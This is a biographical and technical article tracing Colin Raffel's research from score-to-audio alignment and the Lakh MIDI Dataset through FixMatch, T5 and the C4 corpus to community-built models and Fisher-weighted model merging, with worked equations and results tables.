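# Colin Raffel's career, from music information retrieval to open language models

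## Music, Columbia and the Lakh MIDI Dataset, to 2016

Colin Raffel is a machine learning researcher whose early work was on music. He is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and associate research director for AI engineering and infrastructure at the Vector Institute, an AI research center in the same city. He received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2016, then worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and later at the University of North Carolina and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He has worked in Toronto since 2023. He is best known for T5, a language model from his years at Google, and for arguing that many contributors should build AI models in the open, as programmers do with open-source software.

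Almost all of Raffel's research, early and late, uses neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, such as replacing every negative value with zero, to give a = σ(Wx + b). The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. It often uses labeled data, in which each input, such as a recording, comes with its correct answer, such as the times of its beats. Labels are scarce because people usually have to write them by hand. Raffel's Vector Institute profile still lists methods that need little or no labeled data among his lab's main interests.

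A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning-Based Methods for Comparing Sequences* (2016), Raffel notes that "food" is much more likely than "dirt" to follow "I am hungry, please give me". Developers can train a language model on ordinary text because the text already contains the next word the model has to predict. They first train it on a very large general body of text, which is expensive and is called pretraining. They can then continue training it on a smaller set of data for a particular use, which is called fine-tuning.

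### From circuits to LabROSA

Raffel started with hardware, speaking in 2008 about voltage-controlled resistance at a festival of circuit bending, the hobby of rewiring cheap electronic toys and instruments to make new sounds. In 2010 he gave seminars at Stanford on a model of bucket-brigade devices, the chips that delay the signal in old echo pedals, and on an improved audio format compatible with MP3. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Oberlin College in 2009 and a master's in music from Stanford in 2010, according to the Vector Institute. His doctorate, in electrical engineering, is from Columbia.

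There he joined LabROSA, the Laboratory for the Recognition and Organization of Speech and Audio, which Dan Ellis ran. The group wrote programs that extract information from sound, such as who is speaking, which artist is playing, or which notes are in a recording. When applied to music, this work is called music information retrieval. Ellis had worked with Robert Turetsky on lining up recordings with digital scores as early as 2003. In 2011, he and Thierry Bertin-Mahieux, with two colleagues from industry, published the Million Song Dataset, a catalog of facts and measurements about a million pop recordings. Raffel's thesis builds directly on both projects.

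Ellis gave advice mainly when asked, and Raffel compares him in the acknowledgments to "an interested bystander". Brian McFee, then a postdoctoral researcher in the group, became a second advisor. Raffel also set up a neural network reading group at Columbia, where he says he learned much of what the thesis required.

### Lining up a score and a recording

The thesis begins with the shortage of labels. Annotating a song by hand takes about as long as the song lasts, or longer, so collections of annotated music were small. MIDI files offered another source of labels. A MIDI file stores which notes are played, when and on what instrument, but no recorded sound. The files take up only a few kilobytes, so hobbyists in the 1990s transcribed and shared huge numbers of pop songs in the format. If a program could find the recording that a MIDI file transcribes and line the two up in time, the notes,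 beats and key in the file would label the recording without anyone having to annotate it by hand.

File names were little help in matching MIDI files to recordings. In *Large-Scale Content-Based Matching of MIDI and Audio Files*, Raffel and Ellis (2015) give a random sample of names that includes "V/VARIA18O.MID" and "d/danza3.mid". They had to compare the music itself, even though a transcription rarely keeps the exact timing of a performance.

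The standard tool for comparing sequences that run at different speeds is dynamic time warping, which dates from work on speech recognition in the 1970s. Let d(i, j) be the distance between element i of one sequence and element j of the other. Let D(i, j) be the lowest total cost of lining up the first i elements of one with the first j of the other. Then

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) }

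with D(1, 1) = d(1, 1). The three options correspond to advancing in both sequences, in the first only, or in the second only. Neither sequence can run backward.

Suppose the score has pitches 1, 3, 4 and the recording has 1, 1, 3, 5, because the player held the first note too long and played the last one sharp. With the difference in pitch as the distance, the recurrence fills in this table of total costs:

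| Score ↓ / Recording → | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **3** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **4** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The cell for 3 and 3 has a distance of 0, and the lowest total among the cells leading into it is also 0, so its total is 0. The bottom-right cell adds |4 − 5| = 1 to that, so the whole alignment has a total distance of 1. Tracing the route with the lowest total back from there pairs the score's first note with the recording's first two notes, the 3 with the 3, and the 4 with the 5. Comparing the notes position by position would have paired 3 with 1 and 4 with 3, and left the recording's final note unpaired.

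For real music, Raffel played each MIDI file through a software synthesizer. He then measured the energy at each of 48 semitones every 46.4 milliseconds, in both the synthesized version and the recording, so each element of a sequence was a list of 48 numbers. He added a penalty for every step that advances in only one sequence, which discourages alignments that stay at one point in either sequence for long.

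Earlier researchers had set such details by hand and checked a few results by ear. Raffel wanted a proper comparison, but no large set of correct alignments existed, so he made one from 1,000 MIDI files of pop songs. He damaged copies of the files by stretching the timing, cutting off openings and endings, and deleting instruments. Because he knew what he had done to each file, he could score any alignment system automatically, and he used an optimization program to search thousands of designs. The simple design he settled on was off by an average of 18.8 milliseconds on the easier set of damaged files, less than half the interval between measurements.

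Raffel then tested the system on 500 real pairs of recordings and MIDI files. He listened to each pair with the recording in one ear and the aligned MIDI in the other, and rated the result without seeing the system's confidence score. The score ranks a randomly chosen good match above a randomly chosen bad one about 98 percent of the time. It is much less sensitive to small faults, so a transcription with a missing instrument can score as well as a complete one.

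### From 1,391 years to a week

The method was far too slow for the number of comparisons Raffel needed. The table has one cell for every pair of elements, so comparing a four-minute song with a 30-second clip requires more than three million cells, each holding the distance between two lists of 48 numbers. One comparison took about 247 milliseconds. Raffel had 178,561 MIDI files and 994,960 preview clips of songs in the Million Song Dataset, and he estimated that comparing every file with every clip would take 1,391 years.

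His answer was pruning, which means using a fast, rough comparison to discard most candidates and running the slow one only on the few that remain. He built two fast comparisons, both with neural networks.

One replaces the lists of 48 numbers with short binary codes. A network f reads the synthesized MIDI, a network g reads the recording, and each turns eight consecutive measurements into a single code of 32 bits. Training lowers this loss:

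L = average of ‖f(x) − g(y)‖² over matching pairs + α × average of max(0, m − ‖f(a) − g(b)‖)² over mismatched pairs

Here x and y are passages that sound at the same moment of the same song, while a and b come from different songs. The first term pulls the codes of matching passages together. The second, weighted by α, pushes mismatched codes apart until they are at least m apart.

The distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ, and a processor can compute it in two instructions. For 10110010 and 10010011, an "exclusive or" gives 00100001, and counting the ones gives 2. Since each sequence is also eight times shorter, the table of distances has 64 times fewer cells. Computing the distances became about 1,500 times faster, and finding the best path through them about 62 times faster.

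Raffel and Ellis's first version used 16-bit codes and ranked the correct recording first for only 15.2 percent of MIDI files. To keep the correct recording in 95.9 percent of cases, they had to retain 10,000 candidates. They traced most of the failures to the beat tracker, which set the timing of the measurements and often found different tempos in the MIDI file and the recording. For his thesis, Raffel replaced beat tracking with fixed time intervals, doubled the length of the codes and enlarged the networks. The correct recording then came first 59.2 percent of the time and was among the top 98 in 95 percent of cases. He still estimated that the full job would take about 1,000 days.

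The other shortcut does away with time warping altogether and gives each song one vector of 128 numbers, so that comparing two songs means measuring a single distance. The difficulty is to get from a sequence of any length to a vector of fixed length. Raffel used a simplified form of attention, a technique that Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced for machine translation in 2014. A small network a gives each moment h[t] of the song a score, and exponentials turn the scores into weights that add up to one:

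ω[t] = exp(a(h[t])) / Σ exp(a(h[k])),  c = Σ ω[t] h[t]

The result, c, is a weighted average over the whole song, and further layers turn it into the final vector. Averaging discards the order of events, so this comparison is crude, but it takes about 400 nanoseconds.

| Method | Time per comparison | Candidates to keep for a 95% chance of holding the right one | The same for a simple method without learning |
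|---|---|---|---|
| Full time warping | 247 milliseconds | – | – |
| Binary codes | about 0.5 milliseconds | 98 | 25,944 |
| One vector per song | about 0.0004 milliseconds | 70,445 | 242,573 |

The last column is the evidence that learning the codes helped. Averaging and rounding the raw measurements also produces short codes, but they rule out far fewer wrong answers.

Raffel ran the methods from fastest to slowest. The vectors cut nearly a million clips to 100,000, the binary codes cut those to 250, and full time warping ranked the rest. A search that would have taken 2.8 days per MIDI file took 109 seconds. On test files, the pruning discarded the correct recording 5.4 percent of the time, and the correct recording ranked in the top five 94.6 percent of the time. As Raffel points out, these figures somewhat overstate the system's accuracy, because his own aligner had already aligned every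 pair in the test set. Processing the whole collection took about seven days on 32 processors.

### The Lakh MIDI Dataset

Raffel announced the Lakh MIDI Dataset by email on August 9, 2016, and Queiroz forwarded the message to a Brazilian forum (*Lakh MIDI Dataset v0.1 released*, 2016). A lakh is 100,000 in the Indian number system, and the name plays on the Million Song Dataset. Raffel's release page, *The Lakh MIDI Dataset v0.1*, gives a total of 176,581 unique MIDI files, of which he had matched and aligned 45,129 to recordings. The thesis gives slightly different totals, 178,561 and 45,612, and later users often quote the thesis's file count. Raffel collected all the files from public websites with an automatic scraper.

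One file can match many recordings. Raffel reports that a transcription of John Lennon's "Imagine" matched six versions of the original, ten covers, a hip-hop track that samples it, and a Neil Young song with the same chords. Matches like the last are errors, which occur because the method compares harmony and tolerates differences in instruments. The problem is worst in house music, where Raffel warns that one track may match dozens of unrelated remixes. He also left a few thousand files in the dataset that are probably corrupt.

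Raffel checked the labels against expert annotations of Beatles songs. Key labels other than C major scored 0.842 out of 1, close to the 0.857 for a website where people list the keys of songs and well above the 0.687 for a leading key-detection program. C major labels scored 0.167. Music software usually defaults to C major, so that label often means only that nobody chose a key. Beat times were less dependable. Many were nearly perfect, but a high confidence score did not guarantee this, because an alignment can be right overall and still be off by a few hundredths of a second, or have its beats at half or double speed.

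A more serious flaw emerged once researchers began using the dataset to train networks to compose music, a purpose Raffel had barely considered. He had removed duplicates by checksum, a fingerprint of a file's exact contents, so a copy with one instrument changed passes as a new file. In *On the de-duplication of the Lakh MIDI dataset*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified at least 38,134 files to remove as duplicates, about a fifth of the total. Their best single detector caught only a third of the files whose names indicate the same song. Some of those are different arrangements, which the detector was not meant to catch, but the true number of duplicates could well be higher. Duplicates matter because researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets. If near-copies of a song land in both, a model can do well on the test by memorizing. Choi and colleagues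 list 17 studies that trained models on the dataset, most of which do not mention duplicates.

Raffel distributes the Lakh MIDI Dataset under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone use it with credit. He says that he transcribed none of the files, and that crediting the people who did is not feasible because the MIDI format's copyright field is used so inconsistently. He instead provides a list of the text in those fields. A license on the collection cannot by itself grant rights that belong to the transcribers or the songwriters, a problem Raffel takes up again in his later work on openly licensed text.

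### The software, and who uses it now

During his doctorate Raffel wrote more than 50,000 lines of Python and published all of it. He calls the code "arguably the main product of my PhD work". He wrote the library pretty_midi with Ellis in 2014. Raw MIDI files measure time in ticks since the previous event, and the length of a tick depends on the tempo. At 120 beats per minute and 220 ticks per beat, an event 330 ticks after the last one comes 0.75 seconds later. The library converts ticks to seconds and presents a file as a list of instruments, each with its notes and their start and end times. It can also extract beats or turn the notes into sound.

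Another library, mir_eval, scores the output of music analysis programs against human annotations, so that different laboratories use the same measures. For musical key, it gives 1 point for the exact answer, 0.5 for a key a perfect fifth too high, and 0.3 for the relative major or minor. Raffel wrote mir_eval in 2014 with McFee, Ellis, Eric Humphrey, Justin Salamon, Oriol Nieto and Dawen Liang. He had a smaller part in librosa, a widely used audio analysis library led by McFee. Raffel and Ellis cite its November 2014 version, listing Raffel as one of five authors. The *Lakh MIDI Dataset Tutorial* uses pretty_midi to read the files, librosa to analyze the recordings, and mir_eval to plot the annotations and make them audible. Raffel also helped write Lasagne, a neural network library that he used throughout the thesis.

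Researchers still use the tools and the data ten years later. *Generative Modeling of Bach-Style Symbolic Music* (2026) uses pretty_midi to read Bach's keyboard works. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026) trains several kinds of music generator on the Lakh files, then gives each model four bars and has it continue to as many as sixteen. *Equivariant Music Transformer* (2026) trains its main model on the full collection and runs smaller experiments on the "clean" subset, the files whose names give an artist and title, holding back a random tenth for testing. Choi and colleagues counted 10,355 of the 17,184 files in that subset as duplicates of another file's song. The filters described in *Equivariant Music Transformer* remove files for their length or for long silences, which would not stop versions of one song from falling on both sides of the split.

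*MuScriptor* (2026), an open model that transcribes recordings with several instruments, uses Lakh in the way closest to Raffel's original purpose. Its developers gathered about 1.45 million MIDI files from Lakh and other sources, and turned excerpts into artificial recordings with more than 250 sets of synthesized instruments. They also trained the model on 170,000 real recordings, totaling over 11,000 hours, each with a note-by-note transcription. They obtained most of those transcriptions by synchronizing scores with audio.

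## Google Brain, from the residency to T5, 2016 to 2021

Raffel went straight from his doctorate into the first class of the Google Brain Residency, which began in 2016. The program gave people from many fields a year to do machine learning research with Google's staff and computers. According to *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017), that first class published more than 30 papers, on subjects from robotics to music generation. In *My Year at Brain*, an August 2017 blog post, Raffel compares the residency to "spending a year in a PhD, except you're at Brain". He writes that it resembled the first year of a doctorate without the classes for a newcomer, and one of the later years for an experienced researcher. His blog later carried a guest post for applicants, *Writing a Google AI Residency Cover Letter* (Lee and Eysenbach, 2019), which presents such programs as an alternative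 to a doctorate. Katherine Lee became one of his co-authors on T5.

In one of his papers from the residency, Raffel returned to the alignment problem of his thesis. Ordinary attention weighs the whole input again for each piece of output, so it cannot begin producing output until the input ends. In *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*, Raffel, Luong and colleagues (2017) made attention move only forward, resuming each time from where it last stopped. This let a network transcribe speech while it was still being recorded, with a small loss of accuracy.

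The residency ended in July 2017, and Raffel stayed at Google Brain as a research scientist. In 2018 he published his last two music papers of the period. His co-authors on both included Adam Roberts, Curtis Hawthorne, Jesse Engel and Douglas Eck. MusicVAE turns a short passage of music into a list of numbers and back, so a user can blend two melodies by averaging their lists. Onsets and Frames transcribes piano recordings with two detectors. One detects when notes begin, and the other detects which notes are sounding at each moment. The system starts a note only where the first detector has found a beginning.

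### What was wrong with the tests

By then Raffel was working on the general problem of scarce labels, which had first led him to MIDI files. Semi-supervised learning trains a network on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Researchers usually tested it on a fully labeled collection such as CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. They hid most of the labels, trained one network on all the images and another on only the images that were still labeled, and reported the difference between the two.

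In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena, Raffel and colleagues (2018) found that this procedure made the methods look better than they were. They reimplemented the leading methods using the same network design. They ran 1,000 trials to find good settings for each method, and the same number for the network trained on labeled data alone. An earlier study had reported that one method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85 to 12.36 percent. In the new tests, the same method cut it from 20.26 to 16.37 percent. The two studies used different networks, so the individual figures are not comparable, but the method's advantage fell from about 22 percentage points to about four.

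The usual tests also assumed data that people short of labels would not have. Many papers on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, trained on 1,000 labels and then used about 7,000 more to choose settings, although anyone who had those extra labels would train on them. The unlabeled pictures also always came from the same classes as the labeled ones. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a program that has to tell ten people apart, where a large unlabeled collection of faces from the internet would almost certainly contain none of the ten. They found that accuracy could drop sharply when the classes did not match.

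Their most awkward result for the field was that a simple alternative outperformed the best semi-supervised method. The team first trained a network on ImageNet, a much larger labeled collection with some similar classes, and then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Its error rate was 12.09 percent, compared with 13.13 percent for the best semi-supervised method.

### FixMatch

Two years later Raffel was the last of nine authors on a method that did far better with far fewer labels. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, use the network's own predictions as labels, in three steps:

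1. Alter an unlabeled image lightly, by shifting it a little and flipping it half the time, and have the network give a probability for each class.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, take that class as the image's label. Otherwise ignore the image for now.
3. Distort another copy of the image heavily, for example by changing its colors and blanking out a square, and train the network to give the label from step 2 for this copy.

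Training lowers this loss:

L = average of H(y, f(α(x))) over labeled images + λ × average of 1[max f(α(u)) ≥ τ] × H(ŷ, f(A(u))) over unlabeled images

Here f gives the class probabilities, α is the light alteration and A is the heavy one. The true label of a labeled image x is y, and ŷ is the most probable class for the lightly altered copy of an unlabeled image u. H is the cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. The bracket equals 1 when the highest probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The team set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1, and each training step used 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images.

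If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 for the lightly altered copy and 0.40 for the distorted one, the image adds −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, to the sum behind the second average, and training raises the 0.40. If the first probability had been 0.80, the image would have added nothing. Few unlabeled images pass the threshold early in training, so the labeled ones have the most influence at first, and the unlabeled ones gain influence as the network grows more confident. Earlier methods had to raise λ on a schedule to get this effect.

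With 40 labels, four for each class, FixMatch had an error rate of 11.39 percent on CIFAR-10's test images, compared with 19.10 percent for ReMixMatch, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, and 29.05 percent for UDA. Sohn and colleagues reran all the competitors in the same code, as the 2018 paper had recommended. They also averaged the results over five different selections of labeled images. FixMatch's error rate varied between selections with a standard deviation of 3.35 points, because the results depended on which four images were labeled in each class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ReMixMatch had the lower error rate with 400 labels, at 44.28 percent against FixMatch's 48.85 percent.

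FixMatch mostly reused existing techniques. Sohn and colleagues describe it as a much simplified version of UDA and ReMixMatch, and UDA already ignored predictions below a confidence threshold. *DoubleMatch* (2022), a later extension, attributes FixMatch's large influence to its combination of simplicity and good results. The CIFAR-10 test still had the weakness that Oliver and colleagues had pointed out, since all the unlabeled images belonged to the ten classes.

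### T5: every task as text

Language models can be pretrained without labels, and in 2018 several of them, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, showed how much this pretraining helped with later tasks. Dozens of variations followed. According to Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020), they came so fast that it was hard to tell which improvements mattered and how well they worked together. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues set out to compare them under equal conditions, much as Oliver and colleagues had done for images. The comparison led to a model called T5, short for "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer".

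An appendix lists each author's contributions. Raffel designed the scope of the project, wrote the paper, ran all the experiments in the systematic comparison and contributed much of the code. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, contributed many of the ideas, including the text-to-text format, and ran the final large experiments. Roberts oversaw the engineering and created the dataset. Lee coordinated experiments and wrote the documentation. Sharan Narang helped lead the release of the code, Michael Matena handled the tests on ambiguous pronouns, and Peter J. Liu built the first prototype of the dataset. Yanqi Zhou and Wei Li helped fine-tune the final models.

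Language models of the time often had a separate output layer for each kind of task, such as one that chose among three labels. T5 always takes text as input and produces text as output, and a few words at the start of the input name the task. For "translate English to German: That is good." the correct output is "Das ist gut." When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the sentences are "I hate pigeons" and "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", the correct output is the word "entailment". To rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, the model writes a number such as "2.6" as text. The team rounded the ratings in the training data to the nearest 0.2, which left 21 possible ratings. A model could in principle answer "hamburger" to a question about entailment, which would count as wrong, but the team never saw this happen.

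The format lets the same network, loss and training procedure handle every task, which also made a fair comparison possible. Earlier researchers had tried similar schemes, such as phrasing every task as a question.

### Filling in the gaps

T5 is a Transformer, a type of network built around self-attention. Self-attention replaces the numbers that represent each token with a weighted average over the sequence, much like the average Raffel had used to summarize a song. T5's encoder processes the whole input at once. Its decoder then produces the output one token at a time, using the encoder's results and the tokens it has already produced.

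For pretraining, the team removed 15 percent of the tokens from each passage and trained the model to supply them. Each gap gets its own marker, written here as X, Y and Z:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Thank you for inviting me to your party last week. |
| Input | Thank you X me to your party Y week. |
| Target output | X for inviting Y last Z |

"For" and "inviting" stand next to each other, so they share one marker. The final Z marks the end. If t[1] to t[n] are the tokens of the target output, the loss is

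L = −Σ log p(t[k] | input, t[1], …, t[k−1])

Training raises the probability of each correct token, given the damaged sentence and the correct tokens before it. In this example, the target has six tokens, while the full sentence with its period has eleven. Reconstructing the entire sentence worked about equally well, so Raffel and his coauthors chose this scheme mainly because shorter targets reduce the computation needed for training. In the final models, the gaps averaged three tokens.

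### C4

The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that was collecting about 20 terabytes of web text a month. Most of it was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. The team took the crawl of April 2019 and applied a set of simple rules:

- Keep only lines that end in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark and have at least three words.
- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector does not rate as English with a probability of at least 0.99.
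- Drop any page with a word from a public list of obscene words, with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.
- Drop lines that mention Javascript, since these are mostly warnings to switch it on.
- Where the same three sentences occur more than once, keep one copy.

About 750 gigabytes remained, which the team named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Using only the language detector, without the other rules, left 6.1 terabytes of text, but models trained on it scored lower on every group of tasks. Still, the rules remove a whole programming tutorial for a single curly bracket, and a page on any subject for a single listed word. The team did not make permission from rights holders a criterion. It cited the narrower scope of an earlier web dataset, which was limited to Creative Commons text, as one reason to build its own. Later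 web datasets such as FineWeb also start from Common Crawl and filter it.

### One change at a time

The comparison began with a standard model of 220 million parameters, pretrained on about 34 billion tokens of C4 and then fine-tuned on each task. Raffel changed one thing at a time and measured the effect on translation, summarization, question answering and two collections of language tests. The harder collection, SuperGLUE, has eight tests, such as finding what a pronoun refers to or choosing the more likely cause of an event. Ten runs of the unchanged baseline gave SuperGLUE scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so very small differences in this table mean little:

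| Change to the baseline | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4 |
| No pretraining | 53.0 |
| Pretraining by continuing a passage instead of filling gaps | 64.3 |
| Decoder only, still filling gaps | 55.0 |
| The same, with attention in both directions over the input | 68.1 |
| C4 without the filtering rules | 68.0 |
| Wikipedia and books instead of C4 | 73.2 |
| A small part of C4, repeated 4,096 times | 59.3 |
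| Four times as many training steps | 74.7 |
| Four times as many parameters | 78.0 |

Pretraining helped most on tasks with little labeled data. It made almost no difference to English-to-French translation, which had plenty. Training the model to fill gaps in text worked better than training it to continue a passage. The many ways of making the gaps produced similar results, and Raffel and colleagues concluded that further variations were unlikely to improve results much.

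Nearly all of the improvement from training on Wikipedia and books came from one reading test that draws heavily on fiction, where the share of exact answers rose from 26 to 51 percent. Training on text similar to the task's helps, but such collections are small, and a long training run would have to repeat them hundreds of times. In the experiments, repeating a dataset 64 times did little harm, but repeating it thousands of times did a lot of harm, probably because the model began to memorize the text.

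In the comparison of architectures, the full encoder-decoder did best, with twice the parameters of the decoder-only models but about the same amount of computation. Most large language models since then have been decoder-only, however. The T5 team fine-tuned every model for its task, so the comparison did not test how people mostly use language models now, which is by giving instructions to a general model. The team acknowledged that changing one thing at a time has another weakness, since a method that does worse at 220 million parameters might do better in a larger model.

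### Eleven billion parameters

For the final models the team combined the best choices and pretrained on about a trillion tokens, roughly 30 times as many as the baseline. They also mixed the labeled tasks into pretraining. The models came in five sizes:

| Model | Parameters | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 63.3 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 76.2 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 82.3 |
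| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 86.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 88.9 |
| Best earlier model | – | 84.6 |
| Human baseline | – | 89.8 |

The largest T5 model set records on 18 of the 24 tasks, and its average score on SuperGLUE came within a point of the human baseline. The gaps on individual SuperGLUE tasks were larger. T5 scored far above people on two reading tests, which made the team suspect that the scoring favored machine answers. On two other tasks, where people score 100 percent, it scored about 94 and 95. It set no records in translation. From English to Romanian, it scored 28.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best earlier system scored 38.5. The team attributed its translation results partly to pretraining only on English.

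To see how much of the success came from the careful comparison and how much from size, the team trained the original baseline on a trillion tokens too. Its SuperGLUE score on the development data rose from 71.4 to 73.9. T5-Base, which had the same number of parameters and all the design changes, reached 75.6, so the design changes added nearly two points. Going from T5-Base to T5-11B added almost 13 points on the final test.

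Other models passed the SuperGLUE human baseline in early 2021, and today's general-purpose models handle all of these tasks and far harder ones without fine-tuning for each.

The team released the code, C4 and the parameters of all five models, so others could fine-tune T5 without paying for the pretraining. At the end of the paper, Raffel and colleagues worried that people with little labeled data often lack computing power too, and they called for research on cheaper models so that pretraining would help where it was needed most. The final version, 67 pages long, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020.

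### Leaving Google

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill announced on August 5, 2020 that Raffel had joined its faculty as an assistant professor. UNC Computer Science's *Raffel Joins UNC CS Faculty for Fall 2020* (2020) puts his time with Google Brain at four years, which would mean he left that summer. The Vector Institute's *Colin Raffel*, a 2023 speaker biography, lists five years as a research scientist at Google Brain. If those five years include the residency, he stayed until 2021, which means he held a position at Google during his first year as a professor. The exact month he left is unclear.

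He continued to work with Google colleagues. In 2021 he published mT5 with Linting Xue, Noah Constant, Roberts and others. It was a multilingual version of T5, which had been pretrained only on English. ByT5 followed in 2022. It processes text as bytes, the basic units in which computers store characters, so it doesn't need a fixed vocabulary of tokens.

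## North Carolina, Hugging Face and the call for community-built models, 2020 to 2023

When Raffel joined UNC in August 2020, he told UNC Computer Science that he'd had few chances to mentor students at Google and was excited to build a lab. By April 2022 he was also a faculty researcher at Hugging Face, though it is unclear exactly when that appointment began. That same month, UNC Computer Science (2022) announced that the National Science Foundation had given him a five-year grant of more than $535,700 for research on models that a community builds and keeps improving. He left UNC in July 2023, according to *Everyone should have a voice in tech* (Raffel and Amad), but kept the Hugging Face position.

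Much of the work came from his group at UNC. Michael Matena, who had also worked on T5, developed a way to merge models. Derek Tam also worked on merging, and studied whether language models can distinguish accurate summaries from inaccurate ones. Nikhil Kandpal and Brian Lester led Git-Theta, a tool for tracking changes to a model, and Kandpal also studied why models fail to learn facts that are rare in their training data. Haokun Liu worked on forms of fine-tuning that require little compute, and Mohammed Muqeeth worked on choosing which of several specialized modules should handle an input. Raffel's regular collaborators outside the group included Mohit Bansal, another UNC professor, and Leshem Choshen of IBM Research and MIT.

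### BigScience

BigScience was an open research project that Hugging Face coordinated, with hundreds of volunteers from many institutions. Raffel co-authored the paper on T0, a model the project released in 2021. The team further trained a version of T5 on many existing datasets rewritten as plain-English instructions, so that it could attempt tasks it had not been trained on.

BLOOM, the project's best-known model, followed in 2022. It has 176 billion parameters, 16 times as many as the largest T5. Thomas Wang, Adam Roberts and Daniel Hesslow led a study comparing possible designs, with Raffel as last author. Unlike the T5 comparison, it tested models without fine-tuning them for each task. Decoder-only models trained to continue a passage, the design BLOOM uses, did best straight after pretraining. After further training on instructions, models that had been pretrained to fill gaps did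 better. Raffel also co-wrote the paper on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions in many languages.

### The case for building models like software

Raffel made his proposal in a December 2021 blog post, *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*. A shorter version, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, appeared in the February 2023 issue of Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists.

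Raffel complained that a few rich organizations make the pretrained models everyone else uses, and almost never update them. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, which excludes most researchers. People had downloaded BERT tens of millions of times, yet its flaws remained until a better model replaced it. Raffel compared this with the programming language Python. If Python had never changed after its first release, it would lack Unicode, many other common features, and thousands of bug fixes, most of them from outside contributors. He told Analytics India Magazine that open development by a large community is "more effective and equitable" than development behind closed doors. He also worried that outsiders knew little about whether and how OpenAI was improving ChatGPT.

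Contributors to open-source software submit small changes called patches. Automated tests check that the program still works, and a few maintainers decide whether to accept each change. Anyone who disagrees with the maintainers can copy the project and develop it separately, which is called forking. Raffel identified five things that model builders would need before they could work this way.

Community-built models would need small updates. Ordinary training changes every parameter at every step, so sending someone an update means sending the whole model. Raffel, Yi-Lin Sung and Varun Nair had recently shown that training as few as 0.5 percent of a model's parameters could work about as well as training all of them. Another option is to add small trainable modules, called adapters, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

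They would also need to merge changes, which means combining the different sets of parameters that two groups get when they train copies of a model separately.

Models are harder to test than programs. Researchers usually judge a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on dozens of tasks, each of which can take thousands of training steps, and repeating that for every proposed change would require a great deal of computation. Raffel suggested reusing earlier fine-tuning, or building models that handle many tasks without it.

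Raffel adapts the three-part version numbers common in software so that users could see what a model update might break. Going from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 would mean that the parameters had changed with no significant loss of performance on the supported tasks. Version 1.1.0 could alter the architecture but keep most of the parameters, and 2.0.0 could be an entirely new model for the same uses.

The last requirement is reusable modules. A developer might add a component for a new language, or one that looks things up in Wikipedia, much as programmers install a software library.

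The blog post ends with an invented example, a language model called CLAMP. A university with little computing power trains the first version, and two other groups train it further at the same time. The maintainers merge both updates into version 1.0.1. Another group adds a test for English written by non-native speakers, and the maintainers later reject a method for shrinking the model because it fails that test. A group that wants CLAMP to process computer code forks it after the maintainers decide that code is outside the project's scope.

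In Communications of the ACM, Raffel cites BLOOM as evidence that researchers want to build models together, but says they lack mature tools for it. T0, for example, was the third stage in a chain of models, each trained further from the one before, but people had to download each stage as a complete new model.

### Merging models

The simplest way to merge models is to average each parameter. This generally works only if the models have the same architecture and started from the same parameters, as when people fine-tune copies of one pretrained model. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, improved on it by giving more weight to the parameters that matter most to each model. They measure this by the parameter's Fisher information, which for parameter j of model i is

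F_i[j] = average over examples of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i[j])²

Here x is an input, y is an answer drawn from the model's own predictions, and p is the probability the model gives that answer. A high value means that a small change in the parameter changes the predictions a lot. The merged parameter is

θ[j] = Σ λ_i F_i[j] θ_i[j] / Σ λ_i F_i[j]

where λ_i sets the overall importance of model i. If every F is the same and the models are equally important, this is a plain average.

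Suppose a parameter is 0.2 in one model, with a Fisher information of 9, and 0.6 in another, with a Fisher information of 1. The plain average is 0.4. The weighted average is (9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.24, which is closer to the value in the more sensitive model. For small changes, half the Fisher information times the square of the change approximates how far a model's predictions move. Summed over both models, this is 0.20 for the plain average and 0.072 for the weighted one.

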